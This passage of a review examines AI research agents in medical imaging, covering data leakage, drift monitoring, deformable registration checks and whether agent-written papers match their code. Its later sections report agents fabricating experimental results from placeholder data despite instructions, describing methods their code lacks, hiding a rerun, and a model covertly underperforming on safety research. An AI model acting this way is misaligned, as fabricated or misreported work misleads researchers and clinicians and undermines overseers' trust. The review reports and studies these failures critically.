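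Newer models were better at avoiding leakage when they had a precise rule. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict deaths in hospital from synthetic patient records. Some columns, such as length of stay, contained information unavailable at admission. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used such columns in all ten runs when the task didn't specify the time of prediction, but in none when the instructions were to predict at admission and use nothing later. In an earlier batch with older models, GPT-4o used them in four of ten runs under the same rule, and DeepSeek V3 in nine.

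Without the rule, the agents broke no instruction, since the task never specified when the prediction was due. A person with clinical experience would probably have asked. The leak raised AUROC by only about 0.06, too little to look suspicious. A simple program that checked when each column's information became available caught the leak every time. The equivalent check in imaging is to compare patient numbers across the split, which takes a few lines of code if the dataset includes them. AMID's dataset profile, which records whether several images come from one patient, is a step towards this check.

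Agents may be more useful as auditors of other people's work. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions and was not told about the planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of its checkable reports failed a check against the model. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports had no basis in the model. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

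Unlike those flaws, leakage is in the experiment rather than the model, and one small case study tested whether language models can detect it. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models examined a published paper on gesture recognition and agreed that its nearly perfect results were consistent with the same people appearing in both the training and test data. Because this was a single paper with a suspiciously high score, it is little evidence of how often the models would catch a subtler leak or suspect a sound study.

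### ReclAIm

A classifier can get worse when a hospital changes its scanners or its patients change. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system of agents that monitors classifiers and retrains them when that happens. A master agent takes requests in plain language and passes them to three others, which train and run networks, compare their results over time, and fine-tune them. All four use GPT-4.1 and call ready-made tools instead of writing their own training code. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the network's weights close to their old values so that it retains what it had learned.

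Tzanis and Klontzas trained 18 networks on five public datasets of brain MRI, chest CT and chest X-rays. They split each dataset into 60% for development, 20% to stand in for later patients and 20% for fine-tuning. The system fine-tuned a network if any metric was more than 5% lower on the "later" patients than in the original test, which happened for 8 of the 18. In the most prominent example, the accuracy of an InceptionV3 network that detects enlarged hearts fell from 83.2% to 74.1% and recovered to 82.8% after fine-tuning.

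The agents operated their tools reliably. The system chose the right agent, tool and settings in all 60 repeated runs of 12 representative requests. When a network didn't fit in the graphics processor's memory, the system reduced the batch size until it fit.

The evaluation provides much less evidence about whether the system can detect real deterioration. Only the heart dataset is split by time. In the other four, the "later" patients are a random sample from the same source, so there was no real change to detect. A false alarm is likely when each of 13 metrics has a 5% limit, as in the brain tumour results. EfficientNet's accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.1%, but the system fine-tuned it because some of its scores for individual tumour types had dropped by just over 5%.

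The largest drop occurred on the COVID-19 CT scans, even though the data had not changed. InceptionV3's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 60.0%, while the other three networks lost at most two points on the same images. InceptionV3 was also by far the worst affected on the heart X-rays. This suggests a fault in that network or in how the tools ran it, such as a difference in preprocessing, rather than a change in the patients. Fine-tuning restored the score in both cases, which in a hospital could hide a fault that someone ought to find.

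The experiment also can't show whether the agents would avoid leakage, because Tzanis and Klontzas had already separated the patients and their requests pointed the agents to the finished folders. The results are consistent with a clean split. On the same brain tumour slices that Li and Oluwadare used, the four networks had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% to 95.9% on the "later" patients before fine-tuning. That is close to the 92.5% to 94.6% that Li and Oluwadare found with their patient split, and below the 96.7% to 98.2% they found with their leaky split.

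To use ReclAIm, a hospital would need correct diagnoses for its recent patients, and these diagnoses often arrive late or not at all. Tzanis and Klontzas did not compare ReclAIm with an ordinary script that runs the same tools on a schedule. A script would probably handle the comparison step equally well, since the rule is a fixed threshold. An agent would be more useful if it could work out why a score had fallen, but the study did not test that.

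## Deformable registration experiments

Registration is harder to check than classification or segmentation because no expert can supply the correct displacement. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, and a wrong result can score well on most of them. Researchers have also tested agents less on registration than on the other two tasks.

### The displacement and the objective

A registration program takes two images. The fixed image F stays as it is, and the program warps the moving image M to match it. For every point x in the fixed image, the program computes a displacement u(x) that leads to the matching point in the moving image:

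φ(x) = x + u(x)

The program builds the warped image by copying, for every point x on the grid of F, the brightness of M at φ(x). Suppose the tip of the liver lies 40 mm from the edge of the fixed scan and 45 mm from the edge of the moving scan. The displacement there is +5 mm, but the tip has to move 5 mm in the opposite direction, so it is easy to get the direction wrong.

The program searches for the displacement that minimises a sum of two terms. Jena, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration*, use this objective for all the main kinds of method. With the weight λ written out, it is:

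E(u) = difference(F, warped M) + λ × roughness(u)

For two scans of the same type, the difference can be measured as the mean squared difference in brightness. Local cross-correlation is more tolerant, because it depends only on whether the two images get brighter and darker together within a small neighbourhood. Roughness can be measured as the average squared difference between the displacements of neighbouring voxels. Without that term, the program could match a voxel to any voxel of the same brightness, however far away. If λ is very large, the map hardly bends.

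The difference measure has to suit the images. Fluid in the brain is dark on a T1-weighted MRI scan and bright on a T2-weighted one, so a squared difference would give the correct alignment of the two a bad score.

Most pipelines begin with an affine registration, which shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole image using 12 numbers. The deformable step then uses three numbers for every voxel. *Learn2Reg 2024* (2025), an overview of a series of public registration challenges, reports that the images in its brain MRI task, LUMIR, have 160 × 224 × 192 voxels, so a displacement field for one image contains about 20.6 million numbers.

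### Solving each pair or training a network

Classical programs minimise the objective separately for each pair of images and need no training data. *BINDER* (2026), a paper on a new registration method, describes the common ones. ANTs is popular for matching the brains of different people because its maps are flexible but always smooth and reversible (diffeomorphic). NiftyReg builds the displacement from smooth curves called cubic B-splines, and people often choose it for its speed and reliable default settings.

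Learned methods do most of their computation during training. VoxelMorph, a network based on the U-Net, takes the fixed and moving images together as input and outputs the displacement. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the same objective, averaged over many image pairs, so it needs no labels. TransMorph does the same with a transformer. Once trained, either network registers a new pair in a single pass.

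Learned registration methods can be much faster than classical ones. In *Beyond the LUMIR challenge*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured about 4 seconds per pair for VoxelMorph, 8 seconds for TransMorph and 16 minutes for ANTs, all without a graphics processor. In *The LUMirage*, Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2025) say that newer classical programs, including their own FireANTs, often finish a clinical scan in under a second on a graphics processor.

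Training also lets researchers use expert labels, by adding a third term to the objective that rewards overlap between labelled structures in the training pairs. The network can then learn to align structures that brightness alone doesn't separate, and it needs no labels for new scans.

Some methods combine the two approaches by refining the network's output on each new image pair. In the LUMIR comparison, this refinement moved the pretrained network uniGradICON from 14th place to 9th but raised the time per pair from 17 seconds to 21 minutes.

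### Landmarks and folds

The most direct check uses landmarks, which are points that an expert can identify on both scans. If pᵢ is a landmark on the fixed scan and qᵢ is the same anatomical point on the moving scan, the target registration error (TRE) over N landmarks is:

TRE = (1/N) × Σ |φ(pᵢ) − qᵢ|

Target registration error (TRE) is a distance, so lower is better. It measures accuracy only at the landmarks, which tend to be distinctive points that are easier to align than the tissue between them.

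Experts also can't place landmarks perfectly. *Beyond the section plane* (2026) registers neighbouring slices of tissue and tests the result on 284 pairs of landmarks. The mean error fell from 25.0 micrometres to 4.9 after affine registration and to 2.6 after the deformable step. According to the paper, the error is not expected to reach zero even with perfect alignment, because the expert marked two different cross-sections of each cell nucleus. Some errors also remained much larger than the mean, up to 22.9 micrometres.

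A second check looks for places where the map is physically impossible. The Jacobian determinant measures how the map changes volume around a point:

J(x) = det(I + ∇u(x))

Here, I is the identity matrix, and ∇u contains the rates at which the three components of the displacement change in each direction. A value of 1 means the volume stays the same, a value of 2 means the matching region in the moving image is twice as large, and a negative value means the map has folded.

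In one dimension, the determinant is the slope of the map. Suppose a map sends points 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3.5 and 2.5. The slope is 2.5 between the first two points and −1 between the last two. The negative slope means that points 2 and 3 have changed order, so the tissue between them is reversed.

A program can miss this fold if it estimates the slope at each point from the two neighbours, a method called central differences. Suppose points 0 and 4 stay where they are. The estimates are then:

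- at point 1, (3.5 − 0) / 2 = 1.75
- at point 2, (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75
- at point 3, (4 − 3.5) / 2 = 0.25

All three are positive, so the program reports no fold. For reasons like this, Chen and colleagues avoid central differences and measure the volume of folded space directly.

A map without folds can still be wrong. A program that leaves the image unchanged produces no folds, because its Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere. Some image pairs also have no agreed correct map. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted definition of success for registering a healthy brain to one with a tumour.

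### Why perfect overlap can be wrong

Placing landmarks takes expert time, so many researchers measure label overlap instead. They warp the moving scan's labels and compute the Dice score between these and the fixed scan's labels. This tests whether the edges of the labelled structures line up, but not whether the tissue inside them does.

Suppose a liver extends from 0 to 100 mm on both scans and hasn't moved. A faulty map sends the point at 50 mm to 80 mm, evenly stretching the first half of the liver and compressing the second. Both edges are still in place, so Dice is 1. The slopes are 1.6 and 0.4, both positive, so there is no fold. But the map matches a tumour in the middle of the liver to tissue 30 mm away, and a clinic that used it to add up radiation doses would assign the tumour the dose that other tissue received.

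In 2012, Torsten Rohlfing criticised using overlap to measure registration accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite his critique when they warn that training with label maps can lead networks to increase overlap by producing less smooth and plausible deformations. The organisers of LUMIR therefore gave entrants no labels for training and reserved them for evaluation.

Methods can rank differently on overlap and landmark error in practice too. In the LUMIR comparison of 21 methods, a classical program called deedsBCV ranked last on Dice score, at 0.696, but third on landmark error, at 3.10 mm.

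### Learned against classical methods

Jena and colleagues (2024) tested five networks and five classical programs on the 414 brain MRI scans in OASIS, comparing them by Dice overlap across 35 structures. When the networks trained without labels, the best of them, TransMorph, did about as well as the best classical program, Greedy (p = 0.161 for the difference). Most of the other classical programs beat most of the other networks, even on the scans the networks had trained on.

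Their explanation is that aligning brightness aligns labels only as far as brightness reveals the label, and a different network design can't add information that the objective doesn't use. Across four brain datasets, ANTs had higher Dice scores where brightness carried more information about the labels (a correlation of 0.89).

When trained with labels, the networks TransMorph and LKU-Net reached mean Dice scores of 0.855 and 0.904 on OASIS, compared with 0.787 for ANTs. On four other brain datasets, ANTs, NiftyReg, Greedy and FireANTs all did better than the networks. Each of those datasets had its own labelling rules, so what a network had learned from the OASIS labels was partly wrong for them.

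Jena and colleagues also found that papers on new networks had reported low scores for ANTs. Five papers gave mean Dice scores between 0.680 and 0.749, while ANTs scored 0.787 with the recommended settings. The VoxelMorph paper, for example, used smoothing values very different from the defaults. Differences in preprocessing may account for some of the gap, but even the smallest shortfall, 0.038, is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

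LUMIR gave learned methods much better conditions. Entrants had 3,384 T1-weighted brain scans to train on, and the organisers tested the methods on 590 more. The ten highest-ranked methods were all neural networks. The table shows some of the results, and the ranks combine Dice, HD95 and TRE.

| Rank | Method | Type | Dice | TRE (mm) | Folded volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SITReg | learned | 0.785 | 3.09 | 0.003% |
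| 4 | VFA | learned | 0.777 | 3.14 | 0.07% |
| 10 | TransMorph | learned | 0.762 | 3.14 | 0.36% |
| 12 | FireANTs Greedy | classical | 0.752 | 3.15 | 0% |
| 16 | FireANTs SyN | classical | 0.749 | 3.17 | 0.00003% |
| 19 | deedsBCV | classical | 0.696 | 3.10 | 0.0002% |
| 20 | ANTs SyN | classical | 0.703 | 3.48 | 0% |
| 21 | VoxelMorph | learned | 0.714 | 3.53 | 1.22% |
| 22 | No deformation | – | 0.555 | 4.38 | 0% |

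The networks' lead is clearer in Dice than in landmark error. SITReg beat FireANTs Greedy by 0.033 in Dice but by only 0.06 mm in landmark error, which varied by about 1 mm from case to case. Some of the remaining 3 mm of error probably comes from mistakes in placing the landmarks and from real differences between brains, which no method can remove.

The setup of a classical method mattered as much as the choice between learned and classical methods. ANTs and FireANTs both provide the SyN registration method, but FireANTs' version scored 0.046 higher in Dice. An experiment that used only ANTs as its baseline would have made every good network look much better than the classical approach.

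VoxelMorph's result shows why folding belongs in the report. VoxelMorph had a higher Dice score than ANTs, but its maps folded 1.22% of the brain's volume, or about 16 millilitres of tissue in a 1.3-litre brain.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same methods on scans unlike the training data, including other MRI contrasts, patients with Alzheimer's disease and macaque brains. They report that the best networks generally stayed ahead of the classical programs. *The LUMirage* disputes this. Its authors compared VFA with FireANTs on some of the same collections and obtained these mean Dice scores:

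| Scans | FireANTs Greedy | FireANTs SyN | VFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, 133 fine labels | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.595 |
| T1, coarser labels | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| T2 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.552 |
| T2* | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.607 |
| FLAIR | 0.705 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| Ultra-high-field, 1 mm voxels | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.633 |

VFA was close to the classical programs on macaque brains and on T1 scans with coarser labels, but far behind them on T2 scans. It also ran out of memory on the ultra-high-field scans at their full 0.6 mm resolution, where FireANTs gained about two Dice points.

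Preprocessing may explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues prepared all the unfamiliar scans the same way as the training scans, and state that the networks' success depends on this. Jena and colleagues prepared the scans themselves and found that leaving extra padding around the head was enough to make VFA perform much worse. They could only speculate about why VFA's score on the fine T1 labels differed so much from the LUMIR result.

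Each group also has an interest in the outcome. The LUMIR paper's authors include people who entered the challenge, and *The LUMirage* compares its authors' own program with a rival network. *The LUMirage* tests only that one network and leaves out SITReg, the challenge winner. For the T1 comparison, it drops the lowest 5% of each method's scores, which are the failures that would matter most in a hospital.

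Later work has tried to make networks less sensitive to contrast. The next LUMIR challenge, in 2025, was for networks trained on T1 scans that can also register other types. *Zero-shot Multi-Contrast Brain MRI Registration by Intensity Randomizing T1-weighted MRI (LUMIR25)* (2026) describes an entry that randomly remaps the brightness of its training scans so that the network can't rely on any one contrast. It also attributes SITReg's 2024 win to features designed for registration, such as working from coarse to fine resolution and guaranteeing a reversible map, rather than to transformers or Mamba layers. In segmentation, too, transformers and Mamba layers made less difference than their inventors had claimed.

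Datasets outside the brain are often too small to train or test a network. *The Right Prior for the Right Deformation* (2026) evaluates lung registration on ten pairs of CT scans and leaves learned methods out of that comparison because the set is so small. An agent with a few dozen scans of a new organ should therefore start with a classical program and its recommended settings. A network is a reasonable first choice when the agent has thousands of T1 brain scans prepared the same way.

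### Mistakes that don't stop the program

An agent can make several mistakes in a registration experiment without causing a crash. One is to confuse millimetres with voxels. On a scan with 1.5 mm voxels, a displacement of 6 mm is 4 voxels. If the program treats the 6 as voxels, it moves the tissue 9 mm. The LUMIR scans have 1 mm voxels, so the displacement is the same in both units and a test on those scans can't reveal the bug.

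The same problem arises when the grid changes. *The Right Prior for the Right Deformation* registers lung scans at 1 mm resolution and then transfers the displacement to the original grid before measuring the landmark error. If an agent stores displacements in voxels, it has to rescale the displacement values as well as resample them onto the original grid. A displacement of 10 voxels along the body at 1 mm resolution is 10 mm, which is 4 slices if the original slices are 2.5 mm apart.

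Mistakes in axis order can also go unnoticed. Some libraries load a scan with its axes in the order x, y, z and others in the order z, y, x, and the three components of each displacement have their own order. Swapping two components can move tissue sideways instead of forwards, but the array keeps its shape, so the code runs without an error. Published descriptions can be unclear about axis order too. *Learn2Reg 2024* gives the size of the LUMIR scans as 160 × 224 × 192, while *The LUMirage* reports cropping scans to 192 × 160 × 224 for a network trained on them. The two papers may only be listing the axes differently, but an agent that reuses the network has to check.

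The program can also apply the map backwards. In the liver example, the correct displacement is +5 mm, from 40 to 45. With the sign reversed, the program copies brightness from 35 mm, which is 10 mm from the right place, whereas the error without registration is only 5 mm. Scoring the unregistered pair, as Chen and colleagues did, is therefore an easy way to catch this mistake. A related one is to apply φ to the landmarks on the moving scan instead of those on the fixed scan, which gives a wrong TRE even if the images line up.

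The way a program warps labels can change the score even when the deformation is the same. Averaging class numbers produces false labels, as it does when resampling any mask. Two sound alternatives are to take the label of the nearest voxel, or to interpolate a separate mask for each structure and choose the structure with the highest value at each voxel. Switching from interpolated masks to nearest-voxel labels lowered VFA's Dice by about 10 points on the fine brain labels. That drop is three times SITReg's lead over FireANTs Greedy, so an agent that scored its new network one way and its baseline the other could report a false gain larger than any real one in the challenge.

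A pretrained registration network can fail just because an image is a different size from those it trained on. VFA works well on brain images cropped to its training size, but Jena and colleagues report that it "fails catastrophically" when the same images keep their original border and measure 208 × 256 × 256 voxels. Even when it fails, it still outputs a displacement for every voxel.

Tuning all methods equally is as hard here as in segmentation. The weight λ, the difference measure and the number of iterations all affect a classical program's score, and an agent that stops ANTs early to save time weakens the baseline. Lowering λ lets a map bend more, which can raise Dice while adding folds, so an agent that tunes λ on Dice alone may choose a worse map. It needs to report Dice, folding and, if possible, landmark error.

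An agent can detect errors in units, axes and direction by warping a scan with a smooth, made-up displacement and checking whether the registration program recovers it. The true displacement is then known at every voxel. This test is easier than registering two separate scans because both images come from the same scan, so passing it doesn't show that the program will work on two different patients.

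### What agents have done so far

The main benchmarks for imaging agents, ReX-MLE, CamylaBench and AutoMedBench, have no registration task. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included one in Med-AI Bench, which they built to test their own research system in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. The benchmark has 171 cases across 19 tasks. Each task combines three published papers with three modes of working, so registration has nine cases. The system reproduces a paper's method in one mode, develops a new idea from given references in another, and starts from an open question in the third.

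Wu and colleagues report that their system produced better ideas than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and that its experiments ran successfully more often. These scores combine all the tasks, so they don't show how the system did on registration. They also measure whether the code matches the plan and runs, so a program with a reversed displacement could still score well.

NeuroAgent (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed example of an agent that runs registration software. It prepares brain scans for analysis by converting the files, correcting distortions and calling established packages such as FreeSurfer, FSL and Elastix. Several of these steps involve registration. For example, NeuroAgent aligns the successive frames of a PET scan to compensate for head movement, and it transfers brain regions from a structural MRI scan to a diffusion scan. The PET step is rigid, meaning it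 only shifts and rotates the image.

If a script crashes, NeuroAgent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. After a successful run, it checks that the output folder contains the expected files with the expected names and header properties. A registration that puts the brain in the wrong place can still run without crashing and pass this check.

The evaluation of NeuroAgent has the same gap. Zhong and colleagues tested its preprocessing code on 33 cases, checking whether each script had valid syntax, called the right tool, used the correct file paths and met the rules for its step. With the best language model, Qwen3.5-27B, 84.8% of the cases passed every check. (The paper's conclusion gives 72.7%, the figure for several of the other models.) None of the checks measures how well two images line up, and the paper doesn't compare NeuroAgent with a pipeline scripted by a person.

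Some indirect evidence suggests that the prepared scans were usable. A combination of classifiers distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.95 using four kinds of data, and 0.86 using structural MRI alone. Good classification doesn't require accurate alignment, though, since a network can learn to classify brains that are a few millimetres out of place. NeuroAgent also reproduced the known thinning of the cortex in Alzheimer's disease, but it took the thickness values from a summary table by the University of California, San Francisco, so that result is little evidence of how well its own preprocessing worked.

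Other agents have similarly weak checks. The system in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (2026) uses ANTs to align brain scans with each other or with a standard brain. Its tool for verifying a registration compares the image headers. Matching headers confirm that two scans share a grid, which can be true even when the registration has warped the brain badly.

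Agents that can look at the images also have trouble with registration. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents operate medical viewers such as 3D Slicer. In one task, the agent compares a patient's brain scans from two dates and can register the later scan to the earlier one. The paper found that registration and other procedures with several dependent steps remained unreliable. Agents lost track of which coordinate space an image was in, chose unsuitable settings or didn't check the result.

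An agent can develop a good registration method when the problem is small and the right answer is known. In *CVEvolve*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 design an algorithm to align X-ray microscope images that had drifted sideways. They simulated 809 pairs of images with known shifts and hid a tenth of them from the agent. On the hidden pairs, the agent's algorithm had an average error of 0.12 pixels, compared with 0.98 for an exhaustive search and 5.59 for phase correlation, a standard method.

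In a second experiment, the agent combined a neural network with conventional methods to align pictures from two cameras that differed in resolution, scale and rotation. The error at the image corners was 0.57 on five hidden pairs, compared with 1.38 for a conventional method. The 0.57 figure is probably too favourable, because Du and colleagues looked at the hidden pairs' scores when choosing which of the agent's algorithms to keep.

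These tasks required the agent to find a handful of numbers per pair, and it could score every attempt against the truth. Deformable registration involves finding millions of numbers, usually with no truth to compare them with. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) show the difficulty of working without reference answers in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, which gave coding agents the separate stages of a study of fly behaviour. Most agents passed a stage called registration, which only scales and shifts the flies' recorded paths into common coordinates. None passed the video tracking stage, where they had no reference answers and had to judge their own output. The agents sometimes plotted their results to check them, but mostly failed to interpret the plots correctly.

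## Whether the written report matches what was run

An automated study ends with an agent writing a paper from its code and logs. The paper can misreport even a sound experiment in four ways, some much easier to spot than others.

| Fault | Example | Signs in the paper | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified method | The paper describes an attention module, but the code has a plain convolution | Usually none | The code behind the results |
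| Number without a run | Training crashed and the agent made up a Dice score | Sometimes an implausible value | Logs and output files |
| Missing run | The agent trained with five seeds and reports the best three | Usually none | Logs of every run, including failures |
| Overstated conclusion | The paper tests a network at one hospital and recommends it for all | Often visible | The description of the data, if it is accurate |

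Logs can reveal a run missing from the report, as long as they cover every run and the agent can't edit them. The final code isn't enough, because the agent may have overwritten the version that failed. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a language model was much better at spotting flawed projects when it had the logs and code as well as the paper.

### Simplified methods in Medical AI Scientist

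Medical AI Scientist, which Wu and colleagues presented in March 2026, covers the whole process from idea to manuscript. Its benchmark has 19 tasks involving medical images, video, health records, physiological signals, text and combinations of these. Its three modes are reproducing a published method, innovating from given references and exploring an open question.

With 57 cases in each mode, the experiment succeeded on the first run in 91% of cases for reproduction, 93% for innovation and 86% for exploration. The success rate was between 60% and 75% for GPT-5 and between 40% and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, training had to finish with a falling loss and no exploding gradients, and save a valid file of network weights. There was no minimum accuracy, so if most of the retinas in a dataset are healthy, a network that learns to call every retina healthy could pass.

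Two language models also rated how fully the code carried out the plan, and the system's average scores were between 3.67 and 4.30 out of 5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when a planned method is too demanding, the code may "implicitly simplify or degrade certain components". A paper based on the plan would still describe those components in full. The system writes its text from code and logs as well as the plan, which should help, but it draws its architecture diagrams from the method specification. If the specification isn't updated, a diagram could show a module that the code lacks. To avoid this, Camyla rewrites its method description to match the winning code.

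Ten experts judged the system's papers on only one of the 19 tasks, classifying diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). They read 20 manuscripts, some by the system and the rest by people who had published at one of three conferences (MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM), an average of five per source. The system's papers scored about as well as the human ones for novelty, reproducibility, coherence and clarity, and slightly lower for coverage (3.44 against 3.68 out of 5). Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the AI system that also scored Camyla's papers, gave the system's papers an average of 4.60, compared with 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI.

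The abstract concludes from this that the system's papers approach MICCAI quality and consistently surpass those from ISBI and BIBM. That is a broad claim for so few manuscripts on a single task. The experts were rating manuscripts, so a high reproducibility score means that the description looked complete, not that anyone reproduced the result. One of the system's papers did pass peer review at the International Conference on AI Scientists, which accepted 36.8% of 114 submissions.

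### Made-up results in MLR-Bench

Coding agents have also reported results of experiments that never ran. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Judging by the logs, when the agent hit an error or a missing software package that it couldn't fix, it often wrote code to generate plausible numbers and carried on. It did this even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

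Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One noticed that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. An AI judge that also had the code and logs found more. A reader can only spot a made-up number if it is implausible, and an agent that has read the literature can make up a plausible one. A made-up Dice score of 0.86 for kidney tumours would look normal next to the scores in *nnU-Net Revisited*.

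In a second analysis, Chen and colleagues compared their own research agent with The AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results, and more than half described methods that the code didn't implement. Almost all of The AI Scientist-v2's papers had both problems. Half of the papers by the team's own agent contained references that were wrong or didn't exist. Two AI judges looked for these problems and people checked only what the judges flagged, so the analysis missed any fabrication that both judges overlooked.

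These rates are for language models from early 2025, and none of the ten tasks was medical. The 2026 review that found no significant cheating suggests that newer agents can do better, but it covers only two AI research projects. No comparable count seems to exist for current agents in medical imaging.

An agent can also fail to report that it made little effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so, but nobody has shown this for medical imaging.

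### Task complexity and human help

One defence against made-up numbers is to make every number traceable. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in January 2025) presents a system called data-to-paper. The system takes ChatGPT through 17 steps, from exploring a dataset to writing each section of a paper, and checks the code for common programming and statistical mistakes. It can also link each number in the finished paper to the table it came from, and from there to the lines of code that produced it.

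The links show where a number came from, but not whether the analysis was right. The team had the system write ten papers using two public datasets, a US health survey and a record of Twitter interactions between members of Congress. The tables matched the analysis in all ten papers, but two papers were seriously wrong. One drew conclusions that went beyond its correct analysis, and the other used a faulty analysis.

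The team then gave the system the research goals and data of two published studies to see whether it would reach the same results. The system wrote ten papers for each version of a task.

| Task, without human help | Papers with errors |
|---|---|
| Choose a question and answer it (two datasets) | 2 of 10 |
| Measure the effects of a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit | 2 of 10 |
| Predict how deep to place a child's breathing tube, comparing a few models | 10–20% |
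| The same prediction, comparing all the models in the original study | 90% |

The last two tasks differ almost only in the number of models, so the length of the analysis seems to have caused most of the failures. This matters for imaging, where a study may compare a new network with a dozen baselines. Ifargan and colleagues also found that the system needed more attempts to complete the broader analyses, and they suggest using that as a warning sign.

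A little human help made a large difference. With two or three one-sentence comments per run, usually about the code, the system wrote accurate papers even for the hardest version. The comments had to come from someone who could see what was wrong. The team published three of these papers, too few to estimate an error rate.

The figures for unaided runs are also rough, since eight correct papers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate between 44% and 97%. The study used old versions of ChatGPT and no images, so the increase in errors with task size is more informative than the error rates themselves.

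### Good plans and silent coding errors

A paper can match its logs and still be wrong because the code departed from the plan. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, looked for such errors in the analysis of clinical data. (They are a different team from the one behind Medical AI Scientist.) They used records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covering 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration. An earlier study had published the data and its code, which provided reference answers.

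The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team used through a chat window, a coding tool and Cowork, the most independent of the three. In each run, it had to propose research questions, write and carry out an analysis plan, or carry out a plan the researchers had written. The team ran each combination of interface and task three times, for 27 runs in total. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished.

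All nine of the agent's plans chose suitable statistical methods. One was the Cox model, which estimates how strongly a factor is linked to the rate at which patients reach an outcome. In the reference analysis, every five extra letters an eye could read on the chart at the start was linked to a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision (a hazard ratio of 1.434).

The code was less reliable than the plans. The counts below come from the study's text and its table of individual runs, and one run can be counted in several rows.

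| Error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the main analysis | 7 of 9 with the agent's own plan |
| Put the number of injections in the Cox model although the researchers' plan excluded it | 8 of 8 with that plan |
| Hazard ratio for reaching good vision at least 7% too low | 5 of 16 with a reported value |
| Didn't disclose a rerun after a crash | 1 |
| Summary with a clinically important error | 2 of 17 |

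The errors in the eye counts and the Cox formula triggered no error messages. The 184 eyes were missing because the code used a strict inequality, such as "greater than" instead of "at least", which drops every case on the boundary.

Some of the errors made little difference. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the missing eyes. Five runs gave the hazard ratio as 1.075 per letter instead of per five letters. The study marks this as incorrect, but it is equivalent to 1.075⁵ = 1.436 per five letters, almost exactly the reference value. With all ratios expressed per five letters, 11 of the 16 are within 1% of the reference. The other five range from 1.22 to 1.33, and the lowest implies a 22% higher rate instead of 43%.

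Four of those five runs used the researchers' detailed plan, which largely solved the problem of missing eyes. (According to the study's text, all eight completed runs with this plan included the right number of eyes, but its table gives 5,809 for one of them.) The plan also called for a more complicated data layout that tracks injections over time. The agent reproduced the layout but ignored the instruction to leave the injections out of the formula. A similar error in an imaging study would be a program that loads scans with metal artefacts even though the plan excludes them.

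Independent runs often made the same mistake. In all three runs where the coding tool used its own plan, it left out the same 184 eyes. Comparing answers across repeated runs would not have caught this error.

The written results matched the logs in nearly every run. In one run, the first script crashed and the agent reported results from a corrected script without mentioning the change. This omission probably did little harm, but a similar one in an imaging paper could hide that a network failed to train with most seeds.

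Of the 17 narrative summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had serious ones. One of the two wrongly reported that a drug improved the chance of reaching good vision. In the other, the code had split the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949, and one effect came out reversed. The summary described better starting vision as "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision. An eye specialist might have doubted that claim from the text alone, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

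The agent also didn't check the assumptions behind its models in any of the original runs, but it did in 17 of 18 runs when the team told it to run diagnostics. Several variables in the reference analysis violated an assumption of the Cox model, so matching that analysis doesn't prove that another one is right.

This small study covered one agent and one dataset, which had no images and which people had already cleaned. It is still good evidence that a sound plan and accurate reporting don't guarantee correct code.

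### The case studies of OpenScientist

The published results of OpenScientist, an open-source research agent, are more favourable. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent writes hypotheses, runs analyses and searches the literature over ten cycles by default. Their preprint appeared in March, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in November.

In one case study, OpenScientist analysed data from 325 people to find which blood marker best predicts whether a brain scan will show amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It chose the same marker as a separate human analysis, and the AUROC values were almost identical. The researchers checked every script and found that all the reported results matched the code.

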